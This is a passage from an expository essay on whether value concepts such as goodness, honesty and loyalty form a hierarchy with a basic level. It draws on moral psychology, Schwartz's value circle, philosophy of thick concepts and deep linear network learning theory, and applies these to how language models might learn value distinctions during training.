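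Some of this advantage arises because people regard violations of purity and liberty as rarer than the rest, and would give them low likelihoods whatever they knew about the person. Landy and Bartels therefore asked another 367 people to judge each act seven times, once with no information about the person and once after learning of a prior violation of each of the six foundations, and subtracted the first judgement from the other six. With the derived tree, a prior violation from the same superordinate category raised the estimate by 13.3 points, and one from a different category raised it by 3.6. With the theory-based tree, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. The derived tree still did better, but the two are hard to separate, partly because they share ten of the eighteen pairings that each groups together. Sixty-two per cent of people leaned toward the derived tree, most of them slightly. In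 a final experiment, which did not subtract the baseline, 96 per cent leaned that way.

These experiments compare one tree of moral concepts with another. They are good evidence that people do not sort violations into individualizing and binding ones when they predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that moral concepts form a tree at all. Landy and Bartels take it as a working assumption that concepts form a taxonomy, and cluster analysis produces a tree from any data. The judgements are also about people, and Landy and Bartels suggest that participants may be assigning the offender to a type, such as "rule-breaker" or "bully", which is not the same as a broader value. The categories also left out honesty, which Landy and Bartels consider an especially strong candidate for a missing virtue.

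In the table, the likelihood falls by 8.5 points between two violations of the same foundation and two violations of different foundations within propriety. It falls by at least another 12 points when one violation lies outside propriety. If the basic level is the one with the sharpest boundaries, the broad category would be a better candidate than the single foundations. This is only a hint, however, because the rarity of liberty and purity violations exaggerates the second drop.

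### The value circle

Landy and Bartels studied what people condemn, while the psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied what people want. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The 1992 version of his theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one course of action can serve both, while opposite values conflict. Achievement is next to power because both promote the self, and across from benevolence, which promotes the welfare of others. Schwartz groups the ten into four "higher-order" values. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, adding humility and face (the wish to protect one's public image) in places the earlier version had left empty. The table follows the order of the circle, so its first and last rows are also neighbours. Schwartz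 calls the ten values "basic" because he considers them fundamental, not because they are at a basic level of abstraction.

| Higher-order value | Ten original values | Nineteen refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring, dependability |
| Self-transcendence or conservation | (none) | Humility |
| Conservation | Conformity | Interpersonal, rules |
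| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security | Societal, personal |
| Conservation or self-enhancement | (none) | Face |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Resources, dominance |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement or openness to change | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Action, thought |

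Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, tested these three levels of the theory as a hierarchy. In their questionnaire, 3,261 people in nine countries read short descriptions of other people and rated how much each resembled them. The researchers specified in advance which answers should vary together because of a shared narrow value, which narrow values should vary together because of a shared broader one, and so on upward. On one common index of how well the model fit the data, it met the usual standard (0.055, where the limit was 0.06). On another it fell slightly short (0.884, where the standard was 0.90), which the researchers attributed to the model's complexity.

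The narrow values depended on the broader ones much as the theory predicts, but the hierarchy is not a strict tree. The model's middle level held the original ten values plus humility and face, and five of these twelve had two higher-order parents each. Humility, face and hedonism had two by design, and the researchers had to give conformity and achievement a second parent before they accepted the model. Four of the original ten values have no narrower kinds, so they stay the same at the level below.

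### Why a circle is not a tree

In a tree, any two categories are either nested or separate. All beagles are dogs, and no dog is a cat. Suppose the distance $d$ between two things is how far up the tree one has to go to find a category that contains both. Then for any three things $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$d(x,z) \le \max\{d(x,y),\, d(y,z)\}.$$

In a tree of categories, a beagle and a poodle join at "dog", and a poodle and a Siamese cat join at "animal", so a beagle and a Siamese cat must join at "animal" or lower. The value circle breaks this rule. Power, achievement and hedonism are consecutive on the circle. If each step has a length of 1, achievement is at distance 1 from both power and hedonism, but power and hedonism are at distance 2 from each other. A tree has to group achievement with either power or hedonism and separate it from the other, which discards a relation that is real according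 to the theory.

Some values are still more inclusive than others. Self-transcendence is broader than benevolence because it covers a longer arc of the circle, which includes benevolence's arc. But nothing fixes where the arcs begin and end. Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues say that if values form a continuum, there are many "somewhat arbitrary" ways to divide it. By contrast, Rosch and colleagues expected objects to have a basic level because they denied that the world is a continuum.

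Category utility can still be used here because it can score any division into groups, whether or not the groups belong to a tree. We could therefore calculate whether four, ten or nineteen slices of the circle predict features best. But if features were spread evenly around the circle, shifting every boundary by half a slice would leave the score unchanged, so the best-scoring categories would only be a convenient size. One set of boundaries would be better than another only if the features bunched together at some points.

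Distances on Schwartz's circle reflect people's priorities, because he derived it from ratings of how important each value is. If people who prize wealth also tend to prize social power, the two values end up close together, even though their meanings could be quite different. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked about meaning directly, in seven studies with a total of 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil. In the first, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of pairs of 16 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Other participants sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle.

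The circle is therefore a plausible picture of value concepts as well as of priorities, although the two are not interchangeable. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which values that people judged similar in meaning tended only modestly to be similar in importance (a correlation of −0.26 between similarity and the difference in importance). A method that places items on a flat map will always produce a flat map, and clustering will always produce a tree, so choosing between the map and the tree would require fitting both to the same judgements and seeing which leaves less unexplained.

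### Finding the levels

Even if one accepts a loose hierarchy, the schemes disagree about which values belong at which level. Honesty was the middle rung on the ladder from "being good" to telling a buyer about a known fault. In Schwartz's scheme it is at or near the bottom, as one of the 57 specific values that make up the original ten. It comes under benevolence, which comes under self-transcendence. The next table compares the places of four values, using the nearest equivalent where the names differ.

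| Value | Schwartz | Moral Foundations Theory | Landy and Bartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Benevolence, within self-transcendence | Not a foundation | Not tested |
| Loyalty | Benevolence, within self-transcendence | Binding | Propriety |
| Equality or fairness | Universalism, within self-transcendence | Individualizing | Propriety |
| Obedience or authority | Conformity, within conservation | Binding | Propriety |

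Loyalty has a different parent in each column. The schemes use different criteria (shared goals, functions in a group, and what people expect of an offender), and each may be right about its own subject. Objects can also belong to cross-cutting categories, as a knife can be both cutlery and a weapon. We therefore can't say what the level above loyalty is without specifying the purpose of the classification.

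The psychologist Gregory Maio has proposed another set of three levels: the system of values, single values such as equality, and "instantiations", the concrete situations and acts that people connect with a value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) uses these levels. The lower two resemble the steps of a taxonomy, but the top one does not, because the system is a pattern of relations between values and not a broader value.

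Hanel and colleagues compared the lower two levels, single values and particular acts. They asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, to list typical situations in which one of 23 values would matter and what people would do in them. The examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways, and also varied a great deal within each country. British participants, for example, often answered "recycling" for protecting the environment. In a second study, 677 people could match examples to the values they came from, even when only participants in another country had produced them. Single values therefore seem to mean much the same thing in different countries, though the acts that come to mind vary. This is some reason to give single values a special place over particular acts, but not over broader values such as benevolence, because nobody was asked to list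 examples for those.

Values are also linked to their instances less reliably than the concept of a dog is linked to dogs. Hanel and colleagues report that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less strongly, and that people in Turkey who value equality more tend to support gender equality slightly less. Gender equality is a kind of equality, but valuing the general concept evidently does not carry over to every kind. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Mental representations of values and behaviors*, also found that one behaviour often expresses several values, and that people differed widely in how they interpreted behaviours meant to express self-enhancement. For example, a man who works late may be seeking power, or money for his children.

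### The nearest evidence: traits and events

The best evidence for a basic level outside the world of objects comes from personality traits, some of which, such as honesty, are also values. People can describe a colleague broadly as "good", more narrowly as "conscientious", or more narrowly still as "punctual". In 1991, John, Hampson and Goldberg studied which traits people use and how readily they come to mind. They located the basic level at the broadest terms that still describe behaviour. *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*, a review of research on the main dimensions of personality, uses the same idea to place the "Big Five", a set of broad domains such as extraversion and conscientiousness. It places them just below general evaluation, roughly "good" or "bad", which is the only more abstract level.

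Japanese data support the same conclusion. Yamaguchi and Hisano (1996), in *The availability of personality traits in the hierarchical structure*, started with four levels and found that traits at the second level from the top were relatively informative. Participants also preferred that level when describing particular people, but their choice depended on how desirable the trait was and who they were describing. Desirability is not a concern when people name objects such as chairs. But nearly all values are desirable, some much more than others, so an experimenter would have to control for desirability before attributing a preference for "honest" over "good" to the level of the word.

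Events are relevant too, because telling a lie and keeping a promise are events. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, built nine taxonomies from categories that participants supplied. People then listed significantly more attributes for middle-level events than for superordinate ones, but not significantly more for subordinate events than for middle-level ones. Rosch and colleagues had found the same pattern for furniture and fruit. Features of persons and actions were relatively more common for superordinate events, while concrete features of the event itself were relatively more common at the lower levels.

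Later experiments on routine social events used more of the tests developed for objects. Participants again listed many more actions at the middle level than at the top, and hardly any more at the bottom than at the middle. They were fastest to recognise an action as part of an event when the event had a middle-level name, and they mostly chose middle-level names for short stories. But when people judged the similarity of pairs of stories, the contrast between same-category and different-category pairs was greatest for superordinate events, whereas for objects it is greatest at the middle level. The likelihoods that Landy and Bartels collected for moral violations showed a similar pattern, with the largest drop at the edge of propriety. Events therefore appear to have a basic level, but it is less sharp and less stable than the one for objects.

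The basic level also varies between languages. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes the verbs for eating and drinking in Maniq, the language of a foraging people in southern Thailand, and finds that the basic categories are highly specific. Everyone eats, so cultural importance alone cannot explain such differences, and the study identifies the language itself as another factor. People everywhere also deal with lying, and a language with many separate words for kinds of deceit might have a more specific basic level for honesty than English does.

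For traits, psychologists have shown that people prefer one level of abstraction when they describe others, and that terms at that level are informative. For events, they have also measured how quickly people respond and which attributes they list. The studies of values instead measured how likely one violation makes another, how important people find a value, how similar two values seem and which examples come to mind. None of these studies asked people to choose whether to call an act good, honest or the disclosure of a fault, or timed them as they checked whether such names fit.

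The trait results may not carry over to values, even though the words are often the same. Someone who asks what a new colleague is like learns almost nothing from "good", so the speaker tends to choose a narrower word. But someone explaining why they refuse to take part in a fraud may only need to say "because it's wrong". Attribute lists could also differ. *Representations of moral violations (2016)* treats wrongness, intrinsic harmfulness and holding across cultures as features that people associate with moral violations in general. If participants listed these features for "wrongdoing", that superordinate category would have several attributes, whereas "furniture" had none.

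### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers distinguish between thin and thick concepts, which look rather like two rungs of the honesty ladder. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, express a verdict but give little description of the thing judged. Thick concepts, such as cruel, honest and treacherous, express a verdict and also describe the thing. For example, calling an act cruel condemns it and conveys something about the suffering it involves.

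Bernard Williams gave the distinction its present name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. Whether an act was cruel depends on what happened, and its being cruel is usually a reason against it. Williams doubted that every such concept can be divided into a neutral description and an attitude toward whatever fits it, as R. M. Hare and others had thought. Someone who did not grasp why people object to cruelty could not recognise the next case from a neutral list of features, because the cases belong together only from the point of view of those who care about them.

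Samuel Scheffler, reviewing Williams's book in 1987, thought the division into two classes far too simple, and pointed to concepts such as justice and fairness that fit neither comfortably. Simon Blackburn argued in 1992 that the attitude is not fixed to the word, because speakers can use the same description to praise or to blame, and often their tone decides which. If Blackburn is right, the evaluation in "cruel" comes from how speakers usually use the word and is not part of the concept.

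Thick concepts are tempting candidates for the middle level of value. "Good" is above them and a plain description such as "told the buyer about the gearbox" is below. The trait studies even seem to support the match, since the level they favour is the broadest that still describes behaviour, with pure evaluation above it. Put in philosophical terms, people choose the broadest thick concept they can. (Not every trait qualifies, since "extraverted" describes a person without clearly praising or blaming.)

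But a concept's thickness depends on what it contains, while its level depends on how much it covers. Treachery is narrower than disloyalty, and intellectual honesty is narrower than honesty, yet all four are thick. Thick concepts therefore occupy several levels, and showing that people favour them would not show which of those levels they favour. Scheffler's intermediate cases make it even harder to identify a single layer of thick concepts between two others.

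The terms also change in kind down the ladder, from a verdict to a mixture of verdict and description, and then to description alone. By contrast, "animal", "dog" and "beagle" differ in breadth but are all descriptions of the same sort. If people recognised honest acts faster than good ones, the reason might be that "honest" describes what to look for. An experimenter could separate the effects of breadth and thickness by comparing only thick concepts, such as "disloyal", "treacherous" and the still narrower "treasonous".

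### The case of loyalty

Loyalty shows why the relation between levels of abstraction matters. An accountant who works for a gang and keeps silent about a murder is loyal to the gang, but few people would call the silence good. The silence doesn't seem to be an unusual kind of good act in the way that a penguin, which can't fly, is an unusual kind of bird.

One reply is that loyalty always counts for something, even here, but the murder outweighs it. Loyalty would then fall under goodness in the same weak sense as honesty, since a truthful remark has something in its favour even if it is cruel. But many people would say that loyalty to murderers has nothing in its favour and makes the accountant worse. On that view, loyalty is good only when its object deserves it. Only some loyal acts are then good, so "good" is not the superordinate of "loyal".

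Landy and Bartels's materials contain a milder example. One of their violations of loyalty is making critical comments about one's home country, which some people would call disloyal and others honest, or even patriotic. A participant asked what the speaker will do next must first decide how to classify the act, and that depends on the participant's own values. Two people can agree that a picture shows a beagle without agreeing about anything else, but they may have to agree on what people owe their country before they can agree on whether the remarks were loyal or disloyal.

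## What learning theory predicts about levels

Psychologists have not settled which level of a value hierarchy people use most readily. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived a formula for the order in which one simple kind of neural network learns broad and narrow distinctions. They wanted to explain how children's concepts develop, and they also asked when such a network should favour a basic level. Their examples are canaries and roses, but the mathematics applies to anything with features, including acts.

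### Items, features and distinctions

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its features, such as the ability to fly. A matrix of weights $W^1$ turns the input $x$ into hidden activity $h = W^1x$, and a second matrix $W^2$ turns this into the prediction $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$. The network is linear, so it only multiplies and adds, whereas ordinary networks also pass each hidden value through a curve or threshold. It counts as "deep" only because it has more than one layer of weights. The product $W^2W^1$ is itself a matrix, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but a network with one matrix learns quite differently.

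After each item, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction. If the adjustments are small enough, the network processes many items before its weights change much, so learning depends on the average association between items and features. These associations form a matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$, with a column for each item and a row for each feature. In the simplest version, every item has its own input unit (a "one-hot" input), so nothing in the input indicates that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak, and the network has to learn this from the features.

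Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T}.$$

Each term, or mode, is one distinction in the data. The vector $v^\alpha$ places the items along the distinction, $u^\alpha$ lists the features that go with each end of it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures its strength. Saxe and colleagues ran simulations with four items and seven features. All four items share one feature, the canary and the salmon share another (they can move), the oak and the rose share a third (roots), and each item has one of its own. Every item then has three features, two in common with its partner and one in common with each of the others. The square of a singular value comes from adding the overlaps on one side of a distinction and subtracting those on the other:

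- what all four have in common: $3+2+1+1=7$, so $s = 2.65$
- animals against plants: $3+2-1-1=3$, so $s = 1.73$
- canary against salmon, or oak against rose: $3-2=1$, so $s = 1$

If we replace the four items with an honest disclosure, a kind visit, a fraud and a beating, the animal–plant distinction becomes one between good and bad acts. Membership is a matter of degree, because $v^\alpha$ gives each item a number. On a bird dimension, for example, a sparrow would get a higher number than a penguin. The accountant's silence about a gang's murder could score high on loyalty and below zero on goodness, so the theory allows a loyal act to be bad.

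### Why broad distinctions come first

When the initial weights are small and random, the modes grow almost independently. Let $c$ be a mode's strength in the first layer and $d$ its strength in the second, so that its strength in the whole network is $a = cd$. The remaining error in the mode is $s - a$. Training changes $c$ in proportion to $d(s-a)$, because the error reaches the first layer through the second, and changes $d$ in proportion to $c(s-a)$. Small initial weights keep $c$ and $d$ roughly equal, which gives

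$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the mode's initial strength and $\tau$ is a time constant, which is longer when the learning rate is lower. The curve is S-shaped. A weak mode grows slowly because its own weakness holds back the signal that would strengthen it, then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. To get from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s$, it needs a time of about

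$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

A shallow network has only one matrix, so it has no such feedback. Each mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, and the learning time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, without the division by $s$. The table gives both times for the four items, in units of $\tau$, with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

| Distinction | Singular value | Deep network | Shallow network |
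|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 2.98 | 7.88 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.31 | 7.46 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The deep network learns the broad distinction well before the fine ones, while the shallow network learns them all at about the same time. In the shallow network, the stronger modes finish slightly later only because they have further to grow. The networks differ because growth compounds in a deep network, so it learns even a moderately weaker mode much later.

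For a while, the deep network therefore classes a salmon as an animal but does not distinguish it from a canary. Its estimate that a salmon can fly starts near 0, rises to 0.25 when the network has learned only what all the items have in common, reaches 0.5 when it separates animals from plants, and returns to 0 once it separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones. A network halfway through learning about acts might similarly rate an honest disclosure as comforting, since many good acts are.

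Progressive differentiation, the learning of broad distinctions before finer ones, requires the broad distinctions to be stronger in the data. Saxe and colleagues showed that a simple branching process always produces such data. Each feature starts at the top of a tree with the value $+1$ or $-1$ and has a small chance of flipping at every branch on the way down to the items. Items that separated recently agree on more features, and the singular values get smaller at each level down the tree. If every branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, the time needed to learn a distinction grows exponentially with its depth. This order of learning resembles infants' early use of broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle", but it appears to rule out a basic level in the middle of the tree.

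### When a middle level can lead

Saxe and colleagues reply that most evidence for a basic level comes from naming by older children and adults, so it is compatible with an earlier stage of broad categories. But they admit that people often learn the middle level first in experiments with invented categories, where frequency cannot explain the result. To account for this, they looked for a property of the data that would make a network do the same.

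They began with category coherence, the degree to which a category's members share features that other things lack. Suppose $K_f$ features occur with probability $p$ in the $K_o$ members of a category, and that features otherwise occur with probability $q$, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features in all. The coherence is

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}.$$

When $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not find the category at all, and above 1 it recovers the category more accurately as $C$ rises. This threshold is low enough that, with 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features passes it with a coherence of 1.26 if the first fraction equals 1. For categories within a hierarchy, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as the singular value of the corresponding distinction, so by definition the network learns more coherent categories faster.

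Eight acts are enough to show what this implies. The good ones are two honest acts (disclosing a gearbox fault, admitting a mistake at work) and two kind ones (visiting a sick neighbour, comforting a child). The bad ones are two deceitful acts and two cruel ones. Let each act have similarity 1 to itself, $a$ to the other member of its pair, $b$ to acts in the other pair of its group, and $c$ to acts in the other group. The strength of a distinction, before taking the square root, is an act's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a sibling category:

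- good against bad (group): $1+a+2b-4c$
- honest against kind, or deceitful against cruel (pair): $1+a-2b$
- one act against its partner (act): $1-a$

These numbers are eigenvalues of the table of similarities, and the singular values are proportional to their square roots. With $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0$, the eigenvalues depend only on $b$.

| Distinction | Eigenvalue, $b=0.3$ | Singular value, $b=0.3$ | Eigenvalue, $b=-0.3$ | Singular value, $b=-0.3$ |
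|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group | **2.2** | **1.48** | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Pair | 1.0 | 1.00 | **2.2** | **1.48** |
| Act | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The network first learns to distinguish good from bad if honest and kind acts are positively similar, or honest from kind if they are negatively similar. Negative similarity shifts strength from the level above to the level where the opposition occurs, and does not affect the distinctions below.

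Subtracting the pair eigenvalue from the group eigenvalue leaves $4(b-c)$, so the middle level leads only if $b$ is smaller than $c$, meaning that an honest act resembles a kind act less than it resembles a deceitful or cruel one. With features scored $+1$ or $-1$, similarity is the share of features on which two acts agree minus the share on which they disagree. At $b=-0.3$ an honest act and a kind one agree on only 35 per cent of their features, while at $c=0$ an honest act and a cruel one agree on half. Those features alone would give no reason to put honesty and kindness in one category. A superordinate category grouping honesty with kindness would have to come from other information, such as the fact that people call both good.

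Similarity between pairs, whether positive or negative, has a larger effect in larger hierarchies. If each group contained ten pairs instead of two, a similarity of only $-0.05$ between pairs would give eigenvalues of 0.7 for the group and 1.7 for the pair, while a similarity of $+0.05$ would give 2.5 for the group and 1.5 for the pair.

Category utility can favour a middle level even when no similarities are negative, so category utility and singular values sometimes favour different levels for the same data. In the earlier example of eight objects with 21 features, category utility was highest for the pairs. In the linear theory, the strongest mode for those objects distinguishes the group whose members all share a feature (eigenvalue 11), and the modes that distinguish pairs are weaker (7 each). The results differ because category utility measures how useful a whole level is for prediction,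 whereas a singular value measures how fast a network learns one distinction. A network could therefore learn "animal" before "dog" even if "dog" is more useful for prediction.

The broad level also leads partly because its categories are larger. The group eigenvalue sums similarities over four acts and the pair eigenvalue over two, so a broad category can come first even if its members are only modestly similar. A level that leads because of category size does not count as privileged.

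### Are honesty and kindness negatively similar?

In some collections of acts, honesty and kindness could differ more than good and bad do. If every case is a hard conversation, about a friend's bad novel or a failed exam, honest replies bring unwelcome news and cause distress, while kind ones reassure and leave things out. On most recorded features, an honest reply then resembles a cruel reply more than a kind one. Comparisons that developers built from dilemmas might have this structure, and a network trained on them from scratch should separate honesty from kindness before it separates good from bad.

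This seems less likely across a wider range of acts. In Landy and Bartels's study of moral violations, the further a second act was from the first in the tree, the less likely people thought the offender was to commit it. These are likelihoods, not feature similarities, but if similarities follow the same order, $b$ is greater than $c$ and the model learns the broad distinction first. If good and bad acts are opposites, so that $c$ is negative, the broad distinction's lead grows. With $b=0.3$ and $c=-0.2$, the group eigenvalue is 3.0 and the pair eigenvalue is still 1.0.

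The same pattern appears in word statistics for ordinary nouns. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how much more often two words appear near each other than their separate frequencies would predict. On average, this excess was positive for words close together in the WordNet hierarchy and fell toward zero with distance. Their fitted curve for organisms gives about 0.17 for "flower" and "tree", which are two steps apart, and 0.01 for "flower" and "bird", which are four apart. They proved that a positive, steadily falling curve of this sort makes the broadest branching distinctions in a regular tree the strongest. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec, an older method that represents each word by a list of numbers, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

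So negative similarity between sibling categories seems unusual, at least on average and for nouns with one clear meaning, the only words sampled. Value words may differ because people often write "honest" and "dishonest" in the same sentence. That nearness could make opposites look alike, which would raise $c$ and weaken the distinction between good and bad.

All of this assumes that values form a tree, but Schwartz arranges them in a circle. For items arranged in a circle, Saxe and colleagues found that the modes are waves around it, from the longest to the shortest. If similarity falls with distance around the circle, the network first learns contrasts between opposite halves, such as self-transcendence against self-enhancement, and then ever finer ones. Learning still moves from broad to narrow, but the circle has no boundaries between values and the waves do not add any. Real data can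 also mix structures. In one small example, Saxe and colleagues added a single feature shared by the canary and the rose, perhaps bright colour, and this changed the finer categories. The salmon was now grouped with the oak, although the salmon's own features had not changed. Acts that are both honest and fair, or honest and cruel, could similarly change how other acts are categorised.

### How a new property spreads

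The theory also predicts how far a network extends something new. Suppose it learns that a pine has some unfamiliar property. Saxe and colleagues add an output unit for the property and train only the weights that lead to it, so that the new fact does not disturb old knowledge. If $h_i$ is the hidden activity for the pine and $h_j$ the hidden activity for another item, the network's estimate that the other item has the property is

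$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

An item gets a value of 1 if its hidden activity matches the pine's, and 0 if its activity has nothing in common with the pine's. Hidden activity depends on which modes the network has learned so far, because an item's coordinate on each mode is $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$. Before the network has learned a distinction, its hidden activity is the same for items on either side of that distinction.

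In the example of the eight acts with $b=0.3$, suppose the network learns that disclosing the gearbox fault has a new property, such as "a rater approves of this".

| Distinctions the network has learned | Other honest act | Kind acts | Bad acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good against bad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Also honest against kind | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |
| All, including single acts | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |

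Early in learning, the model extends approval of one disclosure to every good act. Later it extends that approval mainly to honest acts, and at the end only weakly even to those. Saxe and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why older children extend a new fact, such as "a canary is warm-blooded", to fewer animals than younger children do.

With $b=-0.3$, the network first learns to separate honest acts from kind ones. At that stage, approval of a disclosure gives the kind acts a value of $-1$, so rewarding honesty would count against kindness. The effect shrinks to $-0.13$ by the end of learning.

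The rule is also relevant to comparisons, which do not record why the rater preferred an answer. In the fully trained network with $b=0.3$, the new weights spread approval for the disclosure over several levels. About 34 per cent of it comes from what distinguishes the disclosure from the other honest act, 27 per cent from what distinguishes honest acts from kind ones, 20 per cent from the distinction between good and bad, and 20 per cent from what all eight acts have in common.

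If raters approve of both honest acts rather than just one, the kind acts rise only from 0.13 to 0.19. If they approve of one honest act and one kind act, the two remaining good acts both reach 0.40. In this theory, approval generalizes more strongly to the rest of a category when the two approved examples come from different parts of it.

### The argument for language models

Applied to value concepts, the theory suggests the following argument.

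1. In text, acts of the same narrow kind have more features in common than acts that share only a broader kind, so broader distinctions have larger singular values.
2. A language model learns distinctions in order of their singular values during pretraining, as a deep linear network does.
3. It therefore learns to tell good acts from bad before honest from kind, and honest from kind before one disclosure from another.
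4. Feedback on one act spreads to others according to how close their hidden representations are, so it spreads widely early in training and narrowly later.

Even if every step held, the conclusion would be about the order of learning. After long enough training, every mode reaches full strength and the network has all the levels. The order leaves some trace in the finished network, because strong modes take up more of the hidden representation. If training stops early, the network has something close to the best summary of the data that a few distinctions can give, and in ordinary hierarchical data those distinctions are mostly broad. But a model that learned "good" before "honest" might still use "honest" more readily, as adults use "dog" more readily than "animal".

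The first step depends on how similar acts are to one another in text, and the evidence on nouns and moral violations gives it some support. The other steps rely on comparing a language model with a linear network that starts from small weights, receives a separate input for each item, and learns by plain gradient descent without earlier training.

### Do transformers learn from coarse to fine?

Language models are not linear. Saxe and colleagues note that a linear network cannot produce behaviour that depends on context in complicated ways, which is much of what language requires. They justify the simplification by pointing to earlier simulations, in which nonlinear networks showed the same progression, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish, then single species. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ much more from linear networks than those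 nonlinear networks did.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the theory to word prediction. Here the items are contexts, the features are the words that can follow them, and the matrix records which words ever follow which contexts. They proved that if the error is squared and training can adjust each context's representation freely, stronger modes emerge first, at a time proportional to $1/s$. Real language models use a different measure of error and have to compute the representation from the words, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis also tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by the name of a plant. By the 20th pass through the data, the model could separate animals from plants. Finer classes, such as things that live in water, developed between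 the 40th and 200th passes.

Other small transformers also learn in stages. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), models first narrowed the set of possible outcomes and only then learned the exact one. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), single-block transformers first attended to the positions in a sequence that mattered most statistically and added the others later. So there is fairly good evidence that small models learn in stages, starting with the strongest regularities. But only the sentences about organisms contained a hierarchy of kinds, and those came from a template.

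Studies of models trained on ordinary text seem to find the reverse. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow an English-Japanese model through training. Features for particular tokens came first and features for more abstract concepts later, and the model learned meanings within each language before it linked the two. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) mostly detected suffixes and irregular plurals, and later ones had more features for names and technical terms. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) found that models learned shallow syntax by about 4,000 training steps and deeper syntactic structure only after much more training.

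These results conflict with the linear theory less than they appear to. The theory predicts that a network learns the strongest regularities first, and these are broad kinds only if the data consist of items in a tree. In running text, the plural "-s" is a very strong regularity, since it affects thousands of words and what can follow them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis similarly found that the strongest modes in samples from children's stories and Wikipedia mostly produced grammatical groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. Single modes often had no clear meaning, and categories appeared only when the researchers combined several. As usual in autoencoder studies, the features also depend partly on the tool.

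But the results undermine the third step of the argument as stated. A language model probably learns much of spelling and grammar before it learns anything about good and bad acts, and none of these studies tracked value concepts through training. The remaining prediction is only about the order in which the model learns value distinctions relative to one another.

One-hot inputs are a related weakness. They ensure that all similarity between items comes from the features. The theory works equally well if each item activates many input units, provided the patterns for different items do not overlap, but sentences overlap a great deal. "I told the buyer about the gearbox" and "I never told the buyer about the gearbox" differ by one word but describe opposite conduct, while a sentence about correcting an invented reference also describes honest conduct but shares almost no words with either.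 A model may therefore group sentences by topic before it groups them by value, and early feedback about gearboxes could affect how it treats other sentences about cars instead of other honest acts.

### Small weights and the choice of optimiser

Pretraining starts from random weights, so it is reasonable to assume little initial knowledge there. The argument also assumes plain gradient descent, in which larger errors cause proportionally larger weight changes. Many developers now use optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into weight changes) that don't keep this proportion. One is Muon, which rescales each update so that every direction in it has about the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon.

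With a simplified version of the Muon optimizer, a deep linear network no longer learns modes in the order that Saxe and colleagues derived. All modes grow at the same speed, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to grow. The network would start learning the distinction between good and bad at the same time as the finer one between honest and kind, and would finish learning the finer one first.

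The loss of order may also affect what the network learns in the end. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers into four fixed outputs. There were seven input domains, which each coded the numbers differently, and seven output domains, but the network saw only two output domains for each input domain. With gradient descent, it learned the common task and gave correct answers for combinations it had never seen. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others, because it had in effect memorised each one. The optimiser alone can therefore determine whether a network generalises. As a loose analogy, if the domains were car sales, medical advice and essay writing, and the common task were honesty, the network trained with gradient descent would be honest everywhere, while the one trained with simplified Muon would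 be honest only where it had practised.

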